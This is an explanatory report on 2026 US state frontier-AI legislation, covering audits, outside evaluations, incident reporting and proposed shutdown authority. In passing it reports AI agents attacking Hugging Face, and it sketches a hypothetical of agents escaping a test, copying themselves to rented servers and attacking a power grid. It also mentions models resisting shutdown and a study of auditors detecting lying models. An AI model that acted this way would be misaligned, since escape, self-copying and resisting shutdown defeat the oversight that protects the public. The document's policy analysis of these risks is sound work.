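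Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it made Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

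Illinois uses New York's deadlines for reporting incidents, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

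Each year a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. The law firm Akerman says the purpose is to find out whether developers follow their stated protocols. According to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

The Illinois audit checks whether developers did what they promised. An auditor should find nothing wrong in the example of the biological weapons test, but would catch a developer that promised the test and never ran it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification a significant new requirement, because earlier laws relied on what developers wrote about themselves.

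The audits may also help California. If a developer publishes one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will also be checking its promises under SB 53. A published finding that the developer broke a promise would give California's Attorney General evidence for a penalty. California would then get some of the benefit of the audit clause it dropped, two years before that clause would have taken effect.

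Few legislators opposed the bill. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a software vendor's commentary, gives the votes on 27 May as 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. The votes took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain why legislators wanted audits.

Among the state measures of 2026, Illinois's SB 315 best fits the prediction that other states would copy SB 53 and go beyond it. It also fits the ratchet claim's first premise, since its auditors check the published framework. But Illinois did not adopt a duty of care, a required shutdown capability or liability for harm. It also reserved AI regulation to the state, which stops cities and counties from adding their own rules.

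KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) credits Representative Daniel Didech with writing SB 315. Didech had also introduced a wider bill, *HB4705*, which would require audits of large frontier developers and require chatbot providers to publish child protection plans. SB 315 reached the governor's desk with only the frontier provisions.

### California: rules for auditors, not developers

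Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI model to hire an independent verification organization or undergo an audit. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

SB 813 instead sets up a system for approving auditors. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the approval criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization, but the law sets no date for approving the first applicant. In writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI models, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it examines. A developer may pay its assessor at market rates,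 but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Under SB 813, an approved organization must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to report what its audits found, so the state may learn nothing about the models the organization examined.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who offers, sells or carries out a covered AI audit in California to register with the same agency from 1 January 2029, according to the Legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay a fee and give the company they examine a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it has no such powers over a developer that never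 commissions an audit.

Both measures therefore fall below Illinois on the scale, since they regulate the supply of audits and leave the demand to developers. They also went through the Legislature in a form weaker than some of their earlier drafts:

- A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier SB 813 describes a new state commission and a second kind of audit, which would have assessed a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither. It covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.
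- SB 813 no longer offers developers a shield against lawsuits. If a model causes harm, the fact that someone audited it under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could mention the audit to a jury, which could still find it careless.
- An early AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

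The second of these changes made the bill less favourable to developers.

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the field lacked objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits. This resembles the objection to the audit clause in SB 53, that there were too few qualified auditors. The two laws partly address it by setting standards for auditors before anyone has to hire them. If legislators propose compulsory audits again, that objection will be weaker. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and described the laws as a first step towards further requirements.

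But that first step is hard to trace to SB 53. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. AB 1405 had already reached the Senate, where a committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to FastDemocracy. At that stage the bill covered only audits that some other state law required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, so its supporters were preparing for audit laws before SB 53 took effect.

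California's one compulsory audit law of 2026, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. It also allows a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, to sue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's account on Mondaq. This right to sue is closer to liability for harm than anything in SB 53. SB 1119 could apply to some of the same companies, but only because of the chatbots they offer to minors, regardless of how much computing power went into a model or whether it poses a risk of catastrophe. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent AI verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

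### Massachusetts: testing the models

The strictest proposal is part of a Massachusetts economic development bill that also covers housing and speed limits for electric bicycles. The version that the Senate's budget committee sent to the floor would have required large frontier developers to write safety frameworks. It would only have required a commission to consider audits, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. An amendment by Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), replaced the commission's study of audits with two duties to begin on 1 January 2027.

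One is a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The auditor would see unredacted documents, report whether the developer had substantially complied with the bill's main requirements, and detail any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General.

The other duty, which is new, would require a large frontier developer to get an outside evaluation of its models for each type of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The evaluator would test the company's safeguards and consider how far the models could automate AI research, which might make other risks harder to monitor. It would also review the company's own risk report, which the developer must update every 180 days, and state whether it disagreed with any of the claims. One evaluation after each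 risk report would not be enough, because the reports can be 180 days apart.

Besides providing documents, developers would have to give evaluators access to their most capable frontier models and answer relevant questions, though they could insist on confidentiality and on-site review. The evaluator would publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it, with the same kinds of redaction that developers may make. In the weapons test example, the public could learn that an expert thought the company's test was inadequate.

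The amendment would not stop the company from releasing the model anyway. Evaluators would apply their own judgement, since the state sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Attorney General would write standards for evaluators' qualifications, explore licensing evaluators, and study whether licensed evaluators could one day check models against standards for preventing harms that are less than catastrophic. That study could lead towards a state standard, but the bill would not create one.

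How much an evaluator can find depends heavily on access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The Massachusetts text would have given them a legal right to access the model and to get reasonable answers.

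Goyal and her co-authors tried to measure how much such access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal calculations the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large the auditing network was. In one experiment with 1,500 simple models, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had secretly substituted the model's answer to a different input, and seeing inside the model mattered most. In another, the auditor had to spot lies by four large language models, and access to one particular internal layer made the main difference. More access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lies it had not encountered in training.

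By contrast, more questions and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. None of these experiments involved weapons or escaped agents, and two of them used far simpler models than the bill covers. Still, the experiment on substituted answers points to a weakness in the Massachusetts bill, which gives evaluators access to models without specifying whether that includes the models' internal calculations. A developer might only let evaluators type in questions.

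The Senate passed the package on 23 July 2026, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). The House had passed its own version, so the bill went to a conference committee, as Revere Journal's *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill* (2026) reports. The committee was still deciding in early September, and no final version is known since then. Because the bill also includes $575.4 million in borrowing for projects across the state, the AI provisions could pass because the rest of the bill is popular, or be dropped in a deal over something else.

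### How developers' positions changed

Anthropic broke with other technology companies over the Massachusetts amendment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays reporting by The Information. Google and OpenAI opposed requiring evaluations every four months. OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

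In 2025, OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks instead of SB 53. A year later it was recommending a law with mandatory annual audits, and two days after the second letter it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The letters are weaker evidence than they appear that OpenAI has changed its mind. It may have preferred no audits at all and chosen the Illinois model because the alternative was worse. Volokh's point about middle options applies here, since a yearly audit of paperwork looks moderate next to testing every four months. Illinois had also already enacted its law, so copying it elsewhere would add little work for a company that had to comply there anyway. Whatever the motive, a major developer has put in writing that it can accept a compulsory audit, and legislators elsewhere can quote that.

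Anthropic's position changed less, because it had already backed SB 53 in September 2025. But it has gone from supporting a law that lets it describe its own safety work to supporting one that would have others test its models.

Business groups were firmer in their opposition. The Massachusetts High Technology Council, which represents many kinds of technology company, asked the negotiators to drop or substantially revise the testing and audit provisions (MHTC 2026). It also warned against a regime specific to one state, repeating the familiar objection to a patchwork of state laws.

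In a letter on 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, the legislators behind the state laws, called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify. They thought legislation was too slow to rely on because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they said the pact should not replace government action. Their letter supports the ratchet claim's second premise, that the people behind these laws want stricter rules.

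### Bills that stalled or lost provisions

The table includes bills that did not pass and provisions that legislators removed, because counting only the laws that passed would make 2026 look like a steady advance.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure duties and yearly audits of compliance | Enacted in July |
| California SB 813 | State approval of independent verification organizations; audits voluntary | Enacted in September, without the earlier liability shield or "advanced safety standard" |
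| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors from 2029 | Enacted in September, after stalling in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act amendment | SB 53's disclosure duties in place of a release ban; new regulator | Enacted in March; conduct duties removed |
| Connecticut and Virginia verification laws | State-recognised framework for AI audits | Enacted before California's |
| Massachusetts economic development bill | Yearly audits and outside evaluations every 120 days | Passed the Senate in July; no final version known |
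| Michigan HB 4668 | Published safety frameworks | Introduced in 2025; not law by July 2026, and no passage known since |
| Utah HB 286 | Published safety and child protection plans | Failed |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Audits of frontier developers; duties for chatbot providers | Introduced; not known to have passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection from liability for developers that publish safety reports | Introduced; not known to have passed |

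Only SB 315 both became law in 2026 and gave large frontier developers a duty taken from SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks. The Massachusetts bill would be a second, stricter case if it passed. New York went in the opposite direction. In July 2025, before SB 53 was signed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) named Michigan's bill as one of the three most significant state bills on frontier AI, so the signing did not lead to that bill. According to Carnegie, the three bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

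*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern a year later. It sees signs of a consensus on having developers write and publish safety frameworks, and lists laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as examples. The approach they agree on is considerably milder than SB 1047.

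Illinois kept California's $500 million revenue threshold. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a commentator's warning that, as AI grows, this "is actually not that much money". A fixed threshold may cover more companies as the industry's revenues rise, even if legislators never lower it as Chilson predicted they would.

### The White House's opposition

SB 53 became a target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims for a single national AI policy. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws, and called for a federal law to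 override many state rules.

The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. Preemption would require an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that existing federal law already displaces the statute. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) still described challenges to the state laws as a possibility.

Utah provides the clearest sign that White House pressure mattered. In February 2026 the White House told the state's legislators that it opposed HB 286, a bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia. The bill did not become law before the session ended in March. Utah's Republican leaders had more reason than Democratic governors to avoid a conflict with the president, though many bills fail in a short session even without White House opposition.

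Elsewhere the order seems to have had little effect on frontier bills. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In Illinois, every House member who voted on SB 315, including Republicans, supported it. In October, the Associated Press reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, carried by Boston 25 News, that states were still passing AI laws despite Trump's warnings. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing stricter bills, but a table of outcomes would not show this. It also gave states a reason to copy one another. KPMG suggests that their similar requirements could become a national standard in practice.

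Wiener called the administration's position "absurd" because the administration would neither regulate AI nor let the states do so. At the same conference, he said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress adopted it in place of all state frontier laws, companies would still have to follow California's disclosure rules, but Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit begins in 2028.

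## California's proposals of September to December 2026

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing California's two laws on AI auditors, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stricter rules for frontier AI, including some he had vetoed in 2024. In November the agencies produced a plan for state safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a shutdown authority. By 2 December the plan had led to draft bills but no law.

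### From the September order to the draft bills

The order placed duties on state agencies and none on AI companies. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, it gave the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to propose changes to the law on outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a "kill switch", and wider incident reporting. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that Newsom asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not yet require one. Wiener was glad that the framework he had laid out in 2024 was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

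*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at a committee hearing on 28 October.

The agencies' 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, which was both the deadline and the day Bonta sued OpenAI. Newsom released it in Washington two days later and urged Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum for federal rules. According to the Governor, the Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting Cal OES and Newsom's four expert advisers, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Press accounts often credit the report to the four advisers.

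On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. A governor can call a special session but cannot make legislators pass anything in it. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner." Legislative leaders had not publicly committed themselves. Newsom expected his successor to finish the job, but "five, six months later", according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

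Newsom had little time left to get a bill passed. The old Legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, and every pending bill died with it. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) explains that the new Legislature would meet on 7 December for about two hours to organize itself, then break until 4 January, the day Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor. Members can introduce bills on 7 December, but in a regular session California's constitution normally bars a committee from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. For those bills, that would be 7 January, three days after Newsom leaves office.

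A special session would avoid that wait. Only urgency bills, which need a two-thirds vote in each house, would take effect immediately, although CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) says a special session would let the legislation do so. Other laws passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends. If legislators had met Newsom's target and adjourned on 23 December, an ordinary bill would have taken effect on 24 March 2027. The same bill passed in the 2027 regular session would usually take effect on 1 January 2028.

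On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for laws he expected to pass within a few months. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. CalMatters reports that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to "pace" AI development, and that Senator McNerney, the author of SB 813, has proposed state safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Neither proposal could receive a bill number until the new Legislature convened.

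The second order could matter because SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for approving auditors. If legislators made audits compulsory in early 2027, there might be no approved auditors to carry them out. Newsom can tell the agency to work faster, but only the Legislature can require developers to hire an auditor.

In November, Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He also called the report a starting point, which leaves him free to drop or change any of its recommendations.

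As of 2 December, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 were law, and the September order bound state agencies. The report had no legal force, the Legislature had not taken up any bill based on it, and developers had no new duty.

### Who would have to comply

The published summaries differ on who would have to meet the state's safety standards. The Governor of California's announcement describes them as standards "that all AI companies must follow". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the baseline requirements as applying to major developers of advanced models. Saxena likewise writes of outside oversight for "large AI developers".

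The narrower reading is more likely. The report covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk from frontier models, and the governor's office presents the report as building on that law. If the standards covered every AI company, a ten-person start-up selling a scheduling assistant would have to pay for ongoing tests of whether its product could help someone build a weapon. The word "all" in the announcement probably means every covered developer would meet the same standards, instead of each writing its own.

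It is still unclear whether the new standards would apply to frontier developers below SB 53's $500 million revenue line. The press accounts give no revenue or computing threshold, so the answer will depend on the text of the bills.

### State standards and licensed auditors

The agency recommends that the state, not each developer, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with reference to national and international standards. Developers would have to meet the state's standards while training, developing and deploying a model.

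Independent verification organizations would turn those standards into test procedures and keep assessing the models. In the earlier example of the inadequate biological weapons test, an auditor could therefore fail the developer even though it had kept its promise.

The organizations would need licenses, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical skill. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. SB 813 does not require them to report what they find. Compulsory testing would guarantee them a market, and so give them more reason to worry about losing clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are already "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. To address that problem, the agency has suggested that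 the state might assign evaluations to auditors.

It is unclear from the summaries what happens when a model fails. The wording that developers "must follow" a standard suggests that releasing a model in breach of it would be unlawful. But the state could enforce such a rule by imposing a fine after the release or by requiring the auditor's approval before it, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company racing to release its model.

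### Faster incident reports

The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. For an imminent catastrophic risk, it would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's account of the report. California's general deadline would then be shorter than New York's 72 hours.

Developers would also have to report more kinds of events, as Newsom had asked after the Hugging Face breach. With both changes, Cal OES would receive more reports, written earlier and with less known about each. Trade groups had complained in 2025 that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. That complaint is stronger against a two-day limit, though a developer could send a short report and amend it later if the new law kept SB 53's rule on amendments.

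### Shutting a model down

The agency makes two recommendations about shutdown, and press accounts tend to call both a "kill switch". One would require a developer to show that it can stop its own model. The other would give state officials the authority to order the developer to stop it.

To prove the capability, companies would prepare containment protocols with their cloud providers. Al Bayan reports that the measures include stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems. Independent technical bodies would test the protocols periodically and check that an advanced model cannot resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers.

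The shutdown authority would apply only in an emergency. UA.News reports that it would require compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control. The developer must also have failed to deal with the danger. CalMatters describes the power as meant for companies that refuse to act, while Saxena and Al Bayan also include companies that cannot. The wider version makes more sense, because a runaway model is no less dangerous when its developer has tried and failed to stop it.

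Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test, copy themselves to rented servers and begin attacking the control systems of a power grid. Under the recommendations, events would run roughly like this:

1. The developer uses its containment protocol. It stops the test, cancels the agents' passwords and asks the cloud company to suspend the rented servers. If this works, the state has no need for an order.
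2. If the developer refuses or fails, officials may issue an order, but they must choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. If suspending the agents is enough, they cannot also switch off the developer's chatbot, which hospitals and schools may be using.
3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily, but filing the challenge does not suspend it.
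4. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed. Cal OES then investigates, identifies lessons and updates its safety guidance.

Currently, the state would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, and SB 1047 would not have changed that. Under the new proposal, the model would stop first and stay off unless the developer persuaded a judge, a change that could be decisive in a fast attack.

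A quick order is of little use if officials learn of the emergency too late. An attack that lasted one night could be over before even a 24-hour report arrived. The report also acknowledges a physical limit on the power, since officials could not easily disable copies of a model already running on servers that the developer does not control. This is a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download. SB 1047 exempted copies outside the developer's control from the developer's duty, and a new bill would need its own rule for them.

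"Loss of human control" will need a careful definition too. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a folder has escaped control in a trivial sense. If the second ground covered such cases, officials could act against models that posed no threat to anyone, but if it required a likely catastrophe, it would add little to the first ground.

### Limits on using AI to design AI

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The concern is that each generation could build the next faster than people could check it. The agency recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state have the authority to limit the practice.

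The state would hold the power in reserve until automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. A campaign website, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the report, spoke of a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He may have meant a stricter rule for full self-improvement, but the governor's announcement mentions only a power to cap it.

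Disclosure would let the state measure how developers use their chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for agents that design and run experiments on new models. A cap of 20 percent would require it to move 10,000 chips to other work. A real rule would first have to define automated research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems. Counting all such coding would restrict ordinary programming, but if the rule covered only work with no human involvement, a company could escape the cap by having an employee approve each step.

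On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different limit, in which Congress would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors. Anthropic already observes a 14-day waiting period, with an exception for safety research. A waiting period doesn't require classifying every chip, but someone must still decide when an updated model counts as new.

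### The recommendations against SB 1047

The table lists SB 1047's six duties, numbered as at the start of this reference. It then lists two of that bill's lesser provisions and two recommendations that the bill did not contain.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Recommendations of November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasonable care against critical harm | A general duty of care; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Baseline standards written by the state, from training to deployment | Returned in a different form |
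| 2. Full shutdown capability | Developers must be able to stop models under their control | The same ability, with containment protocols that outsiders test | Returned in stronger form |
| 3. Annual third-party audits | Yearly audits of compliance | Continuing tests by licensed organizations, which send unredacted findings to the state | Returned in stronger form |
| 4. Penalties and suits tied to harm | Penalties and damages where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | None in the published summaries | Absent |
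| 5. State oversight board | Nine members approve regulations and guidance | The state sets standards and licenses auditors; the summaries mention no board | Functions returned, board absent |
| 6. Customer checks by computing-cluster operators | Identity checks, records and the ability to shut down a customer's resources | Cloud providers help with containment; the summaries mention no identity checks | Mostly absent |
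| Incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk | Returned in stronger form |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and former employees | Returned |
| Shutdown authority | None; the Attorney General needs an injunction | Officials may order a halt before a court reviews it | New |
| Limits on AI that designs AI | None | Disclosure of computing used; reserve power to impose a cap | New |

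Duty 1 is the hardest to classify. A written standard is stricter than reasonable care in one respect, because a developer would know in advance what it had to do and could not argue afterwards that its own method was good enough. It may also be narrower, because a developer that met every published standard might have no duty to deal with a danger the state had overlooked, which reasonable care would cover. The summaries of the new report describe nothing quite like SB 1047's express ban on release.

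The stronger version of duty 3 differs from SB 1047's audit requirement mainly in timing. SB 1047 would have required an audit once a year, when a model might already have been on sale for months. That bill would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted audits, so regulators' access to the full findings is not entirely new.

The agency wants to restore two of the six duties in stronger form, restore much of two others, and add two powers that Wiener had not sought in SB 1047. Most of these proposals would regulate conduct. If the Legislature enacted them, SB 53's disclosure rules would become the smaller part of California's frontier AI law.

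### Liability for harm

Neither the governor's announcement nor the longer list of recommendations in CalMatters includes liability for harm or damages for victims. A bill would presumably include penalties for breaking the new standards, but a company could owe those even if nobody was hurt.

Newsom's earlier working group had also left out liability. Stein and Harris (June 2025) argued in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that people injured by AI should be able to hold the company accountable, as they can in other industries. They feared that legislators would read the omission as a sign that Newsom would veto any new liability bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047. Legislators get no more encouragement from the 2026 report.

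State standards could still help people who sue under existing law. In the earlier example of the parts distributor, a judge might hesitate to presume carelessness from a broken promise, because each developer chooses its own promises. That objection would disappear if a state standard required every large developer to isolate its hacking tests. The distributor would still have to show that the standard was meant to prevent losses like its own, which would be difficult if the Legislature had written it only to prevent catastrophes. A developer that had passed every test could also show the jury its results, so the standards could help either side in a lawsuit, as the published frameworks can.

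### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest critics wanted stronger measures. AI Special Session supports the report but wants lawmakers to cap automated AI research immediately, because it may be too late once the danger is clear. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants Congress to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Holding a power in reserve lets officials adjust it to future evidence, but its usefulness depends on whether they would recognise the right moment to use it and whether a future governor would do so.

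The report also does not cover discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors told CalMatters that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test models for those other harms later. Opponents who fear that regulation will gradually expand would find this alarming.

Companies are divided. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2025 working group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse every item. Amodei's outline for Congress overlaps heavily with the report. He would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, put independent evaluators inside companies, and let the government block a model that failed safety tests. The summaries of California's plan do not describe any blocking power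 as clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they will commit to third-party monitoring.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals, and his argument applies equally to California's. Freedom Bunker reports that he complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but never mentioned aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also thought that rules only the richest laboratories could afford to follow would let them keep out competitors.

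California's plan partly answers the first complaint, because officials would need compelling evidence, would have to choose the mildest effective measure, and would have to defend their decision before a judge afterwards. These limits would help prevent overreach but would do little about officials who hesitated to act. The strength of the second complaint depends on which companies must comply. If the standards covered only large frontier developers, a start-up like Argil would not have to comply. If they covered all AI companies, he would have a strong case.

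The main civil-liberties problem is that the state would act before hearing from the developer. American courts have accepted this in emergencies. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors halt coal mining immediately when it endangered the public, partly because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing. A California law would be easier to defend if it set a short deadline for the court's review.

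A model differs from a mine, however, because millions of people may use it to write, search and read. An order to silence a chatbot because of its answers would look much more like censorship than an order to stop agents from attacking a power grid, which concerns what the model does. Judges would examine the order against the chatbot under the First Amendment. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help here too, if officials took it seriously.

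The federal objection is about speed and competition with China. Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy" and has dismissed concern about catastrophic AI risk as a "hoax". Competition is a real consideration, since Amodei himself estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that delayed each new model by six weeks could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei nevertheless delayed training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. How long California's tests delayed a release would depend on whether auditors could do most of them while the model was still in training.

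Newsom replied that the federal government had left AI companies to police themselves. Congress could still override whatever California enacts, and Wiener, who won a House seat in November, will soon be voting on that question. According to Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he intends to push for federal audits, an emergency stop and a regulator with real powers, and to oppose any broad preemption of state law. He said he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act.

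## Whether SB 53 caused the tightening

After Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois made audits compulsory, New York created a regulator for large AI developers, and California agencies recommended safety standards and a shutdown authority. This sequence fits the ratchet claim, but it could also have happened if SB 53 had had no influence. Attacks by AI agents on real organisations in 2026 might have led to stricter proposals whatever the law already required. Wiener and his allies had also wanted strict duties since at least 2024 and would probably have kept proposing them.

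All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| | SB 53 made the next step easier | The incidents of 2026 would have produced it anyway | The same legislators already wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Stricter measures gain ground soon after September 2025 | They gain ground only after the attacks | Similar proposals date from before SB 53 |
| Wording | New texts rely on terms, documents and offices from SB 53 | New texts address the failures behind the attacks | New texts repeat SB 1047 |
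| Coalition | Opponents soften once they are used to complying with SB 53 | Opponents soften after the attacks | The two sides stay much as they were in 2024 |
| Stated reasons | Officials cite experience under SB 53 | Officials cite the attacks | Officials cite their earlier bills |

### Timing

In the weeks after SB 53, California seemed to retreat from AI regulation more than extend it. The Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025) reported that technology companies had spent millions on lobbying and threatened to leave the state, and that activists said some politicians had weakened or dropped safeguards as a result. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. In March 2026 New York repealed its release ban, and Utah's frontier bill failed.

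Illinois is the exception, since its legislature voted to require audits before the attack on Hugging Face. Its act also follows SB 53 closely, so of the evidence from timing, it is the best that SB 53 helped a stricter law pass.

Illinois had no frontier AI law when it adopted disclosure and audit requirements in a single act. Massachusetts had none either when its Senate voted for the strictest proposal of the year. SB 53 may have given both states a template, but their legislators voted for strict bills without first having a milder law in their own state.

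California is the clearest case of a state that passed a disclosure law first and then considered much stricter duties, and the timing suggests that the attacks prompted the change. Newsom is not known to have proposed stricter duties for frontier developers in the ten months between signing SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach. He issued his order about two months after the breach. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told Politico, in an interview reprinted in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026).

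Many of the ideas in the order were older than SB 53. In March 2025 the governor's working group suggested that an independent third party evaluate AI models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). McNerney had introduced SB 813 a month earlier, and SB 1047 had included audits and a shutdown capability.

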